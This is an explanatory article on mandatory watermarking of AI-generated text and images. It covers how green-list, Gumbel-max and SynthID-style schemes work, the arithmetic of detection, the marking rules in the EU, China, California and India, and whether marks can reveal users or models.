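# Can mandatory watermarks on AI output leak information about users or models?

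## How AI output is marked, and who could learn what from the mark

In generative AI, a watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a provider places in text, images or sound as its system generates them, so that a program can later recognise the content as machine-made. The word comes from papermaking. In the research survey *SoK*, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) trace the practice to the thirteenth century, when mills fixed thin wire patterns to their moulds so that each sheet showed where it came from.

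Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and several of the largest providers now watermark ordinary text. The mark is meant to disclose only that AI helped produce the content. It might also reveal other information, such as who requested the content, which model produced it, how that model works, or the secret value on which the mark depends. The likelihood of such leaks depends on the technique, which determines what evidence is available and who can access it.

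### Watermarks, metadata, logs and fingerprints

The Act prescribes no single method. Adobe's *The AI watermark paradox* lists watermarks, metadata, logging and fingerprints among the options it leaves open.

A watermark is part of the content itself. Images from ChatGPT, for example, carry SynthID, a signal that Google DeepMind's software embeds in the pixels. A screenshot copies the pixels, and usually the signal with them.

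Provenance metadata is a signed record that travels with the file. OpenAI also attaches Content Credentials to its images. These records follow the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group. OpenAI's help pages say that such a record can include which tool made a file and when. The cryptographic signature lets software confirm who issued the record. A screenshot doesn't carry the record, and many uploads and format conversions remove it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company uses both metadata and watermarks because metadata holds more detail, while a watermark more often survives.

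With logging, the provider leaves its outputs unchanged but keeps copies, typically with the prompts and accounts behind them. It searches these records when someone asks about a suspicious letter. Zhao and colleagues object that such records need a great deal of storage and coordination between companies, could expose private conversations, and cannot cover open models that people run on their own machines.

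Content fingerprinting reduces what the provider has to store. An image company might compute a short digest of every picture it generates, keep only the digest, and compare it later with the digest of a picture found online.

A watermark or metadata record travels with the content, so anyone who obtains the content also obtains the watermark or record, whether or not they can read it. The provider keeps logs and fingerprints in its own store, so what they reveal depends on who can access that store.

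Software can also detect AI text that has no watermark by looking for patterns typical of machine prose. Zhao and colleagues report that the error rates of such tools typically stay above 1 in 1,000, that the tools have no theoretical guarantee against false positives, and that OpenAI withdrew its classifier because of low accuracy. Watermarks are attractive because their owners can calculate how often unmarked text would match the watermark by chance.

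### Tokens, sampling and the key

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The random draw matters more for some words than for others. Raschka gives two examples in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, a lecture for general readers. After "the capital of Germany is", nearly all the probability falls on "Berlin". After "the weather today is cold and", the words "grey" and "overcast" are about equally good, so a random number settles the choice. Entropy measures how uncertain the choice is. For a distribution P over the tokens w, the entropy in bits is H(P) = −Σ P(w) log₂ P(w). It is one bit for an even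 choice between two words and close to zero when one word is nearly certain.

A provider that watermarks its output generates its random numbers from a secret key. A pseudorandom function combines the key with the last few tokens and returns numbers that look random to everyone else but that the key holder can recompute at any time. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a technical post by the French AI company Mistral, compares this to generating coin tosses from a secret seed. The sequence passes for fair tosses, but the person who generated it can recognise it later, because a fair coin would match a given run of 12 results only once in 4,096 tries.

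Since all of this happens at the drawing step, the provider can watermark an existing model without retraining it. This also limits every text watermark, because the key cannot affect the draw when there is only one plausible next token.

### Green lists, keyed sampling and tournaments

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known early method in 2023. At each step, the software uses the key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a green list of favoured tokens and a red list of the rest. It adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token and then draws the next token as usual.

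Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% probability, only "grey" is green, and the bonus δ is 2. The bonus multiplies the weight of "grey" by e², about 7.4, which raises its probability to 88%. If the model is 99.9% sure of a red token, the same bonus raises a green alternative only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The watermark therefore rarely changes tokens the model is nearly sure of, and those tokens carry almost no signal. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) mentions a variant that uses one green list for the whole text. This variant survives editing better, but outsiders can reverse-engineer it more easily.

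In 2022, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, proposed leaving the token probabilities unchanged and replacing only the random draw that selects each token. In his method, which researchers call Gumbel-max, the key yields a number Z for each candidate token, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. The software adds Z to the natural logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum.

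If the model assigns "grey" a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%, their logarithms are −0.51 and −0.92. If the key then yields Z values of 0.2 for "grey" and 1.1 for "overcast", the sums are −0.31 and 0.18, so "overcast" is chosen. The key would yield different Z values after different words. Across all possible Z values, "grey" is chosen exactly 60% of the time, matching the model's probability. The detector recomputes the Z values of the tokens in a text, which requires neither the model nor the prompt. These values are ordinary draws in unmarked text but conspicuously high in marked text.

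Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each word by a knockout tournament. The software draws several candidates from the model's distribution, so a likely word may enter more than once. It uses the key and the recent text to assign each candidate a 0 or a 1 for every round. The candidate with the higher value advances, and the software breaks ties at random.

Raschka gives an example of a three-round tournament in which each word has one value per round. "Grey" has the values 1, 0, 1, "overcast" 0, 1, 0, "gloomy" 0, 0, 1 and "cloudy" 1, 0, 0. Eight entrants form four pairs, and the first round leaves "cloudy", "overcast" and two copies of "grey". In the second round, one "grey" beats "cloudy" on a tie-break and "overcast" beats the other "grey". "Grey" wins the final by 1 to 0. Winners tend to have more 1s than chance would produce, so the detector recomputes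 the values for each word in a text, adds them up and averages the totals. With three rounds, unmarked text should average about 1.5 per word. In Raschka's illustration, the detector's threshold is 2, the marked sentence averages 2.23, and the same sentence with two words swapped averages 1.71. Real systems may run 30 rounds or more.

Researchers call a watermark distortion-free if, averaged over keys, it leaves the probability of any single response unchanged. Aaronson's method is distortion-free, but the green-list method is not, because it makes green words more likely than they would be without the watermark. SynthID-Text has two configurations, one that is distortion-free and one that gives up this property for a stronger signal.

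The distortion-free guarantee covers one response at a time. With a fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt grow more alike, because the same context always produces the same pseudorandom numbers. Providers can reduce this effect by varying the seed, as Mistral does by choosing at random from several sets of keys for each request. A distortion-free watermark is therefore not necessarily undetectable. Undetectability is a stricter property, which requires that no efficient test can detect the mark without the key, even over many responses.

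### A worked detection example

The green-list method gives the simplest arithmetic. Let T be the number of tokens in a passage, γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and G the number of green tokens that the detector counts. A person who writes without the key will hit green tokens a share γ of the time, which makes γT of them on average, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The detector measures how far the count lies above that average, in standard deviations:

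z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

For T = 200, γ = 0.5 and G = 130, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. Unmarked text would reach this score by chance about once in 100,000 passages. The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, which isn't true when a text repeats itself, so well-designed detectors count a repeated phrase only once.

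A watermark is much easier to detect in a longer passage. If 65% of the tokens are green, as here, a passage of 100 tokens scores 3, which happens by chance in about one in 700 passages. A passage of 400 tokens scores 6, which happens by chance in about one in a billion.

Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold. A false-positive target of 1% corresponds to a threshold of z = 2.33, at which a university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100. In 2024, OpenAI cited this problem of scale as one reason for withholding a text watermark it had already built, according to Nemecek and colleagues.

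Editing weakens the watermark signal faster than the number of changed words suggests. The evidence from each word depends on the key, the word itself and the words just before it, so changing one word also spoils the evidence from the next few. If a scheme uses the four preceding words, replacing a quarter of all words at random leaves only about 24% of positions (0.75⁵) with both the word and its context intact.

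### Marks that carry a message

The tests described so far detect only whether a watermark is present, and a watermark that conveys nothing more is called zero-bit. A multi-bit watermark carries a message, called the payload. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 model versions, and 33 bits allow more than eight billion values, enough to give every living person a unique number. *SimpleMark* (2026) presents a working multi-bit scheme for text and cites several others, including BiMark and MirrorMark. Every extra bit draws on the same limited freedom of word choice, and there is little of it in short or factual passages.

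A provider could still trace text with a zero-bit watermark by giving each customer a different key and checking which one matches. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no external test can distinguish such a system from one with a single key for everybody. A zero-bit design does ensure that an outsider can learn nothing about the customer from the text alone.

### Which providers watermark text

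Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024 and evaluated it on nearly twenty million live responses. Users showed no preference between marked and unmarked answers, though Google ran that comparison itself and published only aggregate results.

Anthropic followed in August 2026 with a version of SynthID-Text that changes only the source of the randomness, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The company applies the mark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark now covers models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, including those that customers reach through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the default sampling settings. Supported files, such as PNG images, receive Content Credentials.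 Anthropic states that neither mark identifies a person, an organisation or a conversation. It gives no detection rate in either document.

Nemecek and colleagues independently tested this family of watermarks by running the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two models with public weights. The watermark affected the quality of prose no more than changing the random seed would. Detection was close to chance on computer code. They stress that results for the published method do not show how Anthropic or Google has configured its own, which nobody outside the companies can inspect.

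OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. The company's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the mark would become the default for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. It is off by default for customers of the programming interface (API), who can switch it on anywhere in the world. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, without naming the user or revealing prompts.

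The method limits how much of the entropy in the model's word choice the key can use. Xiang Li, first author of the technical report, explained the idea to the newspaper *China Science Daily* in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). Suppose the model gives "warm" and "cold" an even chance. Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the odds remain even, so the mark is distortion-free, but any one key tilts the draw. An even choice has one bit of entropy and a 70–30 choice has 0.88, so the key has used 12% of the entropy and left the rest to chance. The provider sets the permitted fraction in advance, as an "entropy budget". In Aaronson's method, by contrast, the key and the context completely determine the next word.

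The reserve keeps repeated answers varied, but it makes the mark harder to detect. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, analyse a text of n tokens in which a fraction n^(−p) of the positions still carries the mark after editing. The model's uncertainty at each position, meaning one minus the probability of its likeliest token, shrinks as n^(−q). In the basic form of textGrain, no test can succeed reliably once p + q exceeds 1/2. Aaronson's method has a looser limit of 2p + q = 1. Ignoring constants, detecting the mark in an unedited text of 10,000 tokens requires an uncertainty of about 1% per token with textGrain and about 0.01% with Aaronson's method. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also construct a scheme that gives up just as little entropy as textGrain and stays detectable where textGrain does not, so the budget alone does not explain textGrain's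 weaker detection.

OpenAI published detection rates at a false-positive target of 1%. For psychology text, Rijo reports, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages. Rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". Editing reduced detection the most. According to 樊, detection in 400-token passages fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. Failing to detect the mark in an edited text is therefore weak evidence that AI didn't write it.

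In December 2026 Mistral reported that its own distortion-free method, Keyrings, allowed 91–95% of 256-token responses to be detected at a stricter false-positive target of 0.1%. It also reported that Keyrings beat textGrain and SynthID-Text when all methods reduced the variety of output equally. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or exceeded the approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures. Each company compared its own method with the others, and such rankings depend on the model, the text and the strength of the mark.

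### Who could learn what

Even a zero-bit watermark reveals slightly more than the use of AI. Each provider has its own key, so a positive result from Anthropic's detector points to Claude and gives no information about other companies' models. Beyond that, what someone can learn depends on what else they have.

The provider has the key and usually the account records. A reader has the content, any metadata that came with it, and whatever detector access the provider allows. For text, that access is still limited. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026), Aaronson said he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective tools for the public. State bodies can get more access, since Anthropic counts regulators and law enforcement among the organisations eligible for its detector, and a state may also be able to demand records. A rival company can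 buy access to a model and collect marked output in bulk.

| What someone might learn | Provider | Reader | State | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | From account records, or from the text alone if it carries a user number or a customer's own key | From metadata, if the file names a person or account | By obtaining the provider's records or its help in reading a mark | From metadata, as any reader could |
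| The use of AI | From its own detector | From metadata, or from a detector if the provider grants access | From metadata, or as an approved user of the detector | From metadata, or by noticing the statistical pattern |
| The model | From its logs, or from a payload or key specific to the model | The provider's name from a positive result, and perhaps the model's from metadata | The same as a reader, plus whatever the provider hands over | From statistical study of many outputs |
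| The key | Holds it already | Perhaps an approximation, from a large enough collection of marked text | By obtaining it from the provider | Perhaps an approximation, from bulk queries to the model |

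## What marking laws require the mark to contain

A marking law can require a provider to disclose only that AI made or altered the content, and a yes-or-no signal is enough for that. It can also require the provider to record the company whose system was used, the system's version, the time, and an identifier for the particular output. Each additional detail narrows down where the content came from, and some can lead to the person who requested it. The rules in the EU, China, California and India differ in how much of this data they require and in whether they cover text.

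### The duty in the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solution must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. These requirements concern how well the mark works. The article doesn't mention the provider's name, the model, the time, an item number or the user, so a zero-bit watermark contains enough information to comply.

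The same paragraph exempts a system from the duty to the extent that it performs an assistive function for standard editing, or does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Correcting the spelling of a letter is probably exempt, but writing the letter from a one-line instruction clearly is not. Much everyday rewriting lies between these cases, and the Act gives no numerical boundary, such as a share of changed words. If a provider marks exempt output anyway, the mark reveals that a person had AI tidy up their own draft, which the law did not require anyone to disclose.

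The EU's marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market before then had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) attributes this extension to the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act. That deadline has passed, so older systems must now mark their output too.

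### What the Code of Practice adds

More detailed guidance came on 10 June 2026 in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann et al., 2026), a set of numbered measures that six independent experts drafted for the EU's AI Office. Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, and signing is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act. Measures worded with "will" are mandatory for signatories, while those worded with "encouraged" or "may" are voluntary.

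Measure 1.1 generally requires two layers of marking. The first is digitally signed metadata, for any file format that can carry it (Sub-measure 1.1.1), and the second is an imperceptible watermark (Sub-measure 1.1.2). Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough, and signatories must apply one to plain text longer than 200 tokens.

The only fact the metadata must record is whether AI generated or manipulated the content. Signatories must also sign this record and add a time stamp wherever the system has access to the time. Software checks the signature against the signer's certificate, which normally names an organisation, and the time stamp narrows down when the system produced the file. The Code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concludes that it is the only technology that meets these terms. In practice, the minimum for a picture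 therefore includes a time and usually a company, as well as the use of AI.

Measure 1.3 encourages signatories to go further and record the name of the AI system, the name of the provider and the time of generation. They may also add the model's identifier and version number. For edited content, the measure encourages a record of the type of operation, such as object removal. This entry describes something the user did, so anyone who later inspects an edited photograph can learn that someone removed an object from it.

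Sub-measure 1.1.1 encourages richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". It allows exceptions where such information is strictly necessary or where the user asks for it, such as a photographer who wants a credit in the file. In those cases, the signatory must follow EU data protection law, and the Code encourages keeping the sensitive information in a separate part of the metadata.

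This protection is weaker than it first appears, because the text only encourages it. The binding limit still comes from data protection law. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works on video and technology, had criticised the second draft for lacking privacy wording in this sub-measure, and did not consider the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sufficient. The final text adds that wording but leaves most of the enforcement to the GDPR.

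Sub-measure 1.1.2 has no comparable wording for watermarks, and neither requires a payload nor restricts what one may contain. If a provider puts extra information into a watermark, Measure 2.3 requires the detector's results to include it. Under the Code, the provider and the authorities therefore could not use a payload to share information privately. Data protection law would still restrict a payload that identified a person.

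Logging is optional under the final Code. Freshfields reports that the first draft required fingerprinting or logging "where necessary", whereas Sub-measure 1.1.3 of the final version offers both as supplements and treats neither as sufficient alone. A signatory that uses fingerprinting or logging must restrict it to the output data, protect journalistic sources, let users control what the signatory stores and for how long, and delete logs once they have served their purpose. Bontcheva and colleagues add that the sub-measure creates no general commitment to log or retain prompts. These limits apply to logs that a provider keeps to recognise its own output, but not to the account records and chat histories it keeps to run the service, which are the records most likely to name a user.

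Measure 1.2 requires signatories to try to retain existing metadata marks when their systems transform a file that a user uploads. An item number that one company wrote into a picture's metadata can therefore pass into another company's edited version.

Measure 3.4 gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. One of the four permitted solutions is a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. A text watermark currently identifies its provider only to people with access to the right detector, but a signpost to one company's detector would identify that company to everybody. According to Freshfields, the second draft required a publicly readable watermark for audio, images and video. The final Code also permits a common interface that routes queries between detectors, a detector that several providers share, or a comparable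 alternative. The common interface and the shared detector need not add any information to the content.

### Provider codes and item numbers in China

China's national rules have required much more specific marks since 1 September 2025. The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), available in English in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, distinguish visible labels from hidden ones. Article 5 requires providers to write a hidden label into the metadata of each generated file. The label must state that the content is synthetic, give the provider's name or code, and include a reference number for the content. Article 5 encourages watermarks but does not require them.

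A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, fixes the format. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a newsletter article on Chinese technology policy, the hidden label has these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if AI generated the content, 2 if it may have, 3 if a service suspects that it did |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the AI provider |
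| ProduceID | Unique number that the provider gives the item |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that distributes the item |
| PropagateID | Unique number that the platform gives the item |
| ReservedCode1 and ReservedCode2 | Optional security data, such as a digital signature |

The standard has no field for the user, the model version or the time, but it does provide for two item numbers. When the AI provider first writes the label, it also puts its name and number in the two platform fields. Article 6 of the Measures then requires a platform that recognises or suspects AI content to add its own name or code and its own number. A picture downloaded from a social network can therefore carry one number traceable to the account that generated it and another traceable to the account that posted it, and these accounts may belong to different people.

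Other Chinese rules ensure that providers have identified their users. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), which took effect in January 2023, cover services that generate or edit text, images, audio and video. Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities, for instance by mobile phone number or identity document number, and bars them from offering publishing services to unverified users. Article 16 requires them to mark generated content and save logs. Article 21 requires them to provide the necessary technical and data support during official inspections.

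Under Article 9 of the 2025 Measures, a provider may supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it and the service agreement has made the user's own labelling duties clear. The provider must then store the relevant logs for at least six months. The exception covers only the visible label, so the item number stays in the file's metadata.

Chinese officials present traceability as a purpose of the labelling system. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) summarises a February 2026 article by Yu Yonghe, who heads the regulator's Network Management Technology Bureau. Yu argues that labelling makes it possible to tell which content AI generated, who generated it and where it came from.

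### California's list of hidden data

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942, passed in 2024) requires the longest list of data. It covers images, audio and video but not text. It was originally due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but AB 853, cited here as the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), postponed it to 2 August, the same date as in the EU. The title of the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) gives the wrong day.

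The rules changed again within two months. SB 1000, whose text CalMatters (2026) publishes in its database of state legislation, took effect on 30 September 2026. As far as is technically feasible, the hidden disclosure must now convey:

- the name of the provider
- the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date at which the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

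Only the last entry is new. From 2029, the disclosure must also indicate whether the system is designed mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities. SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million monthly users that had exempted small providers. It also added an exemption for minor changes and, unlike the EU Act, lists them: cropping, resizing, sharpening, adjusting colour, converting the file format and a few others.

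A provider may place the information in the file or behind a link to a permanent web page. The link saves space but does not necessarily reveal less, because a link that is unique to each picture works as an item number.

The EU's and California's marking rules share techniques and a starting date, but they differ on the contents of the mark. California requires the system version and a unique identifier. The European Code makes the version optional and does not mention a unique identifier among the data it recommends. Despite these differences, Bontcheva and two other chairs of the European working group described the EU's rules as "aligned" with California's in a statement on the state senate's page.

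Californian law is also meant to separate information about the machine from information about the person. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a June analysis of SB 1000, gives the definitions that applied before the change. "Personal provenance data" meant personal information, or unique information about a device, system or service that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. It excluded anything inside a digital signature. "System provenance data" meant information about the type of device or service, or about authenticity, that nobody could reasonably associate with a particular user.

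SB 1000 deleted the personal category and kept the system category. Providers must offer a free verification tool that displays any system provenance data it finds. The tool may display personal information only if the person expressly agreed to its inclusion after being warned that nobody can retract it from copies already in circulation. These provisions restrict the provider's tool but do not prevent someone from opening the file in other software, and the Act requires the hidden disclosure to be compatible with widely recognised industry standards.

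The mandatory identifier is hard to classify as either system data or personal data. It may look like an arbitrary string to a stranger, but the provider may be able to match it with an account. SB 1000 does not specify whose ability to make that link matters. It takes its definition of personal information from California's consumer privacy law, which includes data that someone could reasonably link, even indirectly, to a particular consumer. On a broad reading, the law requires providers to embed an identifier that their own verification tools are barred from showing without consent, while a narrow reading treats the identifier as harmless because the public cannot trace it.

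### India's unique identifier

India amended its internet rules in February 2026, effective 20 February. The amendment defines synthetic content as audio, visual or audio-visual material, which leaves out plain text (Business Today, 2026). A summary on the legal directory Chambers describes a duty to add a prominent label and permanent metadata or another technical record of origin, "including unique identifier". Services must not enable anyone to remove the label or the metadata. According to Open's *Centre Notifies Strict Guidelines to Counter AI Misinformation and Deepfakes* (2026), the metadata duty applies where it is technically possible.

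The effect on privacy depends on what the identifier identifies. An identifier shared by all files from one service reveals only the service, while one that is different for every file works like the Chinese and Californian item numbers. The phrase Chambers uses fits either design.

### How an item number can identify a user

An item number contains no name, but it can identify a person when someone matches it with another record that contains the same number. Suppose a picture carries the number 7301. The provider's log may show that account 52 generated item 7301, and its customer file may list the phone number behind account 52. Someone with access to both records could then trace the picture to a person.

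A unique number makes the match exact, but other metadata can also narrow the search. Suppose a service generates ten million images a day at a steady rate. Picking out one of them requires log₂(10,000,000), or about 23.3 bits. A time stamp accurate to the second supplies log₂(86,400), or about 16.4 bits, which leaves roughly 116 candidates. If a tenth of those came from the model version named in the metadata, about 12 remain. The signed and time-stamped record in the European Code can therefore narrow a search considerably even though it has no item number, especially at a provider with few users.

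A provider that stores its outputs could also search for the picture itself. The number makes this easier because the provider does not have to compare images, and the number still works after someone has cropped or recoloured the picture, if the metadata survives. But the provider cannot trace the number to a user if it never stored the number with an account or has since deleted the record. Rules on logs and identity checks therefore matter as much as the contents of the mark. The same kind of number exposes a user more in China, where providers must verify identities and save logs, than at a service that allows anonymous use and keeps no history.

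What outsiders can learn also depends on how the provider chooses its numbers. A random number reveals nothing about the account, but if a provider built the number from a customer code, readers could recognise two pictures as the same customer's work without seeing any internal records. The Chinese standard requires uniqueness and limits the permitted characters, and California requires a unique identifier, but neither requires the number to be random.

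### The requirements compared

The table lists the data that each set of rules requires in the mark. "No" means that the rules do not require the item, not that they forbid it.

| Rules | AI use | Provider | Model version | Time | Individual item | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU Code, files with metadata | Yes | Encouraged, and usually evident from the signature | Optional | Yes, where the system has access to it | No | No, but possible at the user's request or if strictly necessary |
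| EU Code, plain text over 200 tokens | Yes | No, unless the provider chooses a signpost | No | No | No | No |
| China | Yes | Yes, by name or code | No | No | Yes, with a second number from the platform | No, but separate rules require identity checks and logs |
| California (images, audio and video) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| India (audio and visual content) | Yes | Unclear | No known duty | No known duty | Unclear, since the identifier may denote the item or the service | No known duty |

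## Whether a watermark can identify the user

A provider could make its watermark identify users even where no law requires it, either by embedding a user number as a payload or by giving each user a separate key.

When a watermark carries a payload, the provider assigns a user, Alice, a number, say 5,207, and its software steers the word choices in her answers to encode that number in binary. Anyone who holds the key can decode the number from the text, and the provider can look it up in its customer records.

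With separate keys, Alice's text contains no number at all, only an ordinary zero-bit watermark that matches her key.

A user number or a user's own key marks everything that person generates in the same way, which links all of their output. The key holder could still group texts by author after deleting the name from the account. The item numbers that China and California require are different for every file, so two pictures by the same person need not look related. A provider could also give each business customer its own key, which would not identify an employee but could confirm that a leaked memo came from a particular company's account.

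### Why one shared key cannot tell users apart

A zero-bit watermark with a single key for everybody cannot identify anyone. When the software picks a word, it uses the key, the preceding tokens and the model's probabilities, and none of these depends on the account. If Alice and Bob send the same prompt, any particular answer x is therefore equally likely for both of them. Bayes' rule gives the odds that Alice rather than Bob requested it:

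P(Alice | x) / P(Bob | x) = [P(x | Alice) / P(x | Bob)] × [P(Alice) / P(Bob)]

The first ratio on the right is 1, so examining the text doesn't change the odds. The detector adds no information about the user either, because it computes its score from only the text and the shared key. The text may still contain clues to the user's identity, such as a workplace or an unusual topic, but it would contain them without a watermark too.

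The presence of a mark can reveal something about the user if the provider marks only some users' text. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's mark is on by default only in the EU. A positive result therefore hints that the user was in the EU.

Suppose an investigator has 1,000 anonymous ChatGPT passages, 200 of them from EU users, and a detector that finds 80% of marked passages with a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector would flag 160 passages from the EU and 8 from elsewhere, so a flagged passage would have a 95% chance of coming from an EU user, up from 20% before the test. Marked text from API customers outside the EU would lower that figure. Anthropic applies its mark worldwide, so detecting it does not indicate whether the user is in the EU.

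### The arithmetic of a billion users

A payload of n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ users. Thirty bits give 1,073,741,824 values, just enough for a billion people.

The entropy of the whole response limits how many bits a watermark can use to identify the user. If the model's word choices average only 0.1 bits of entropy per token, a 200-token response has 20 bits in total, enough to distinguish about a million users.

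Reading errors also matter more when most of the possible numbers are assigned to users. A billion users would occupy 93% of all 30-bit values, so a misread number would nearly always belong to another customer. With 36 bits, only about one value in 69 would belong to anybody, so a random misreading would usually match no account.

If each user has a separate key, the text doesn't have to encode a user number, but the provider has to test the text against a great many keys. If it tests N keys, each with a false-positive rate of p, it should expect Np false matches. With a billion keys and a rate of 1 in 100,000, a single text would falsely match 10,000 customers on average. Reducing that number to 0.001 requires a rate of 1 in 10¹², and a stricter threshold requires a longer text.

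In the earlier example, half the vocabulary was on the green list and 65% of the tokens in a marked passage were green. For a passage of T tokens, the average score is then

z = (0.65T − 0.5T) / √(0.25T) = 0.3√T

Setting this equal to the required threshold gives the length a typical marked passage needs to reach it. The expected number of wrong matches is 0.001 throughout the table.

| Users to search | False-positive rate per key | Threshold z | Tokens needed |
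|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | about 105 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 4.75 | about 250 |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 6.00 | about 400 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10¹² | 7.03 | about 550 |

The original example needed 200 tokens for a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Searching a billion users takes about 550 tokens, or roughly 400 words. Each thousandfold increase in users adds only about 150 tokens, so a large customer base gives individual users little protection.

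These lengths are somewhat optimistic, because about half of all marked passages would score below the average and go undetected. Detecting 90% of marked passages among a billion users would take about 760 tokens. Editing increases the required length much more. If only 24% of the evidence survives, as in the earlier example of replacing a quarter of the words, the search needs nearly 10,000 tokens.

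An investigator can make up for short or damaged texts by combining several known to have the same author, such as eleven 50-token posts from one pseudonymous account, or by narrowing the list of possible users. An employer trying to identify the user among 1,000 staff needs only about 250 tokens, less than a page.

Computing power is a fairly small obstacle. Testing 550 tokens against a billion keys takes 550 billion evaluations of the keyed function. At ten million evaluations a second, one processor would finish in about 15 hours, and the provider could split the work among many processors to finish sooner.

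### What researchers have achieved

The clearest results for a large number of users come from images. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark-Based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, gave each simulated user a 64-bit string and embedded it in that user's pictures. To trace a picture, their software decodes a string from it and finds the user whose string matches it in the most bits. If no user's string matches in at least 90% of the bits, the software treats the picture as unmarked.

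Seventeen bits are enough to give each of 100,000 users a different string. The extra bits in a 64-bit string let users' strings differ in many places, so that a few decoding errors don't point to the wrong user. If every two strings differ in at least 13 places, a decoded string with six errors is still closer to its true owner's string than to anyone else's. Finding the most widely spaced strings is computationally intractable for large groups, so Jiang and colleagues use an approximate search each time a new user registers.

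The test covered 100,000 users with 100 images each, using pictures from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2 scaled to 128 by 128 pixels. When the images were unaltered, the software identified the right user at least 98% of the time for more than 99.9% of users, and more than 94% of the time for the user with the worst result. Average accuracy stayed close to 100% with a million users. Accuracy fell sharply when JPEG compression used a quality setting below 40, which also visibly degraded the pictures. An adversary who has the decoder can reduce accuracy to zero without spoiling the image.

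False matches are harder to judge from this experiment. Jiang and colleagues found almost none, but they used 1,000 unmarked images, too few to measure a rate much below 1 in 1,000. They also derived a ceiling on the false detection rate (FDR), the chance that an unmarked image matches at least one of s users whose strings were chosen independently:

FDR ≤ 1 − Pr(n′ < τn)ˢ

Here n is the number of bits, τ is the required share of matching bits, and n′ is the number that match by chance. With 64 bits and a 90% requirement, at least 58 bits must match. If each bit has exactly a 50% chance of matching, the ceiling for 100 million users is about 0.05%. If decoded strings are slightly biased toward 0s or 1s and the chance is 55%, the ceiling rises to about 6%.

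Jiang and colleagues assumed 55% when they calculated results for 100 million users, and found that marked images would still almost always be traced to the right person. They measured a rate of false matches well below the theoretical maximum. But a small bias in the decoder that hardly matters with 1,000 users could cause many false identifications with 100 million.

#### Text has less room

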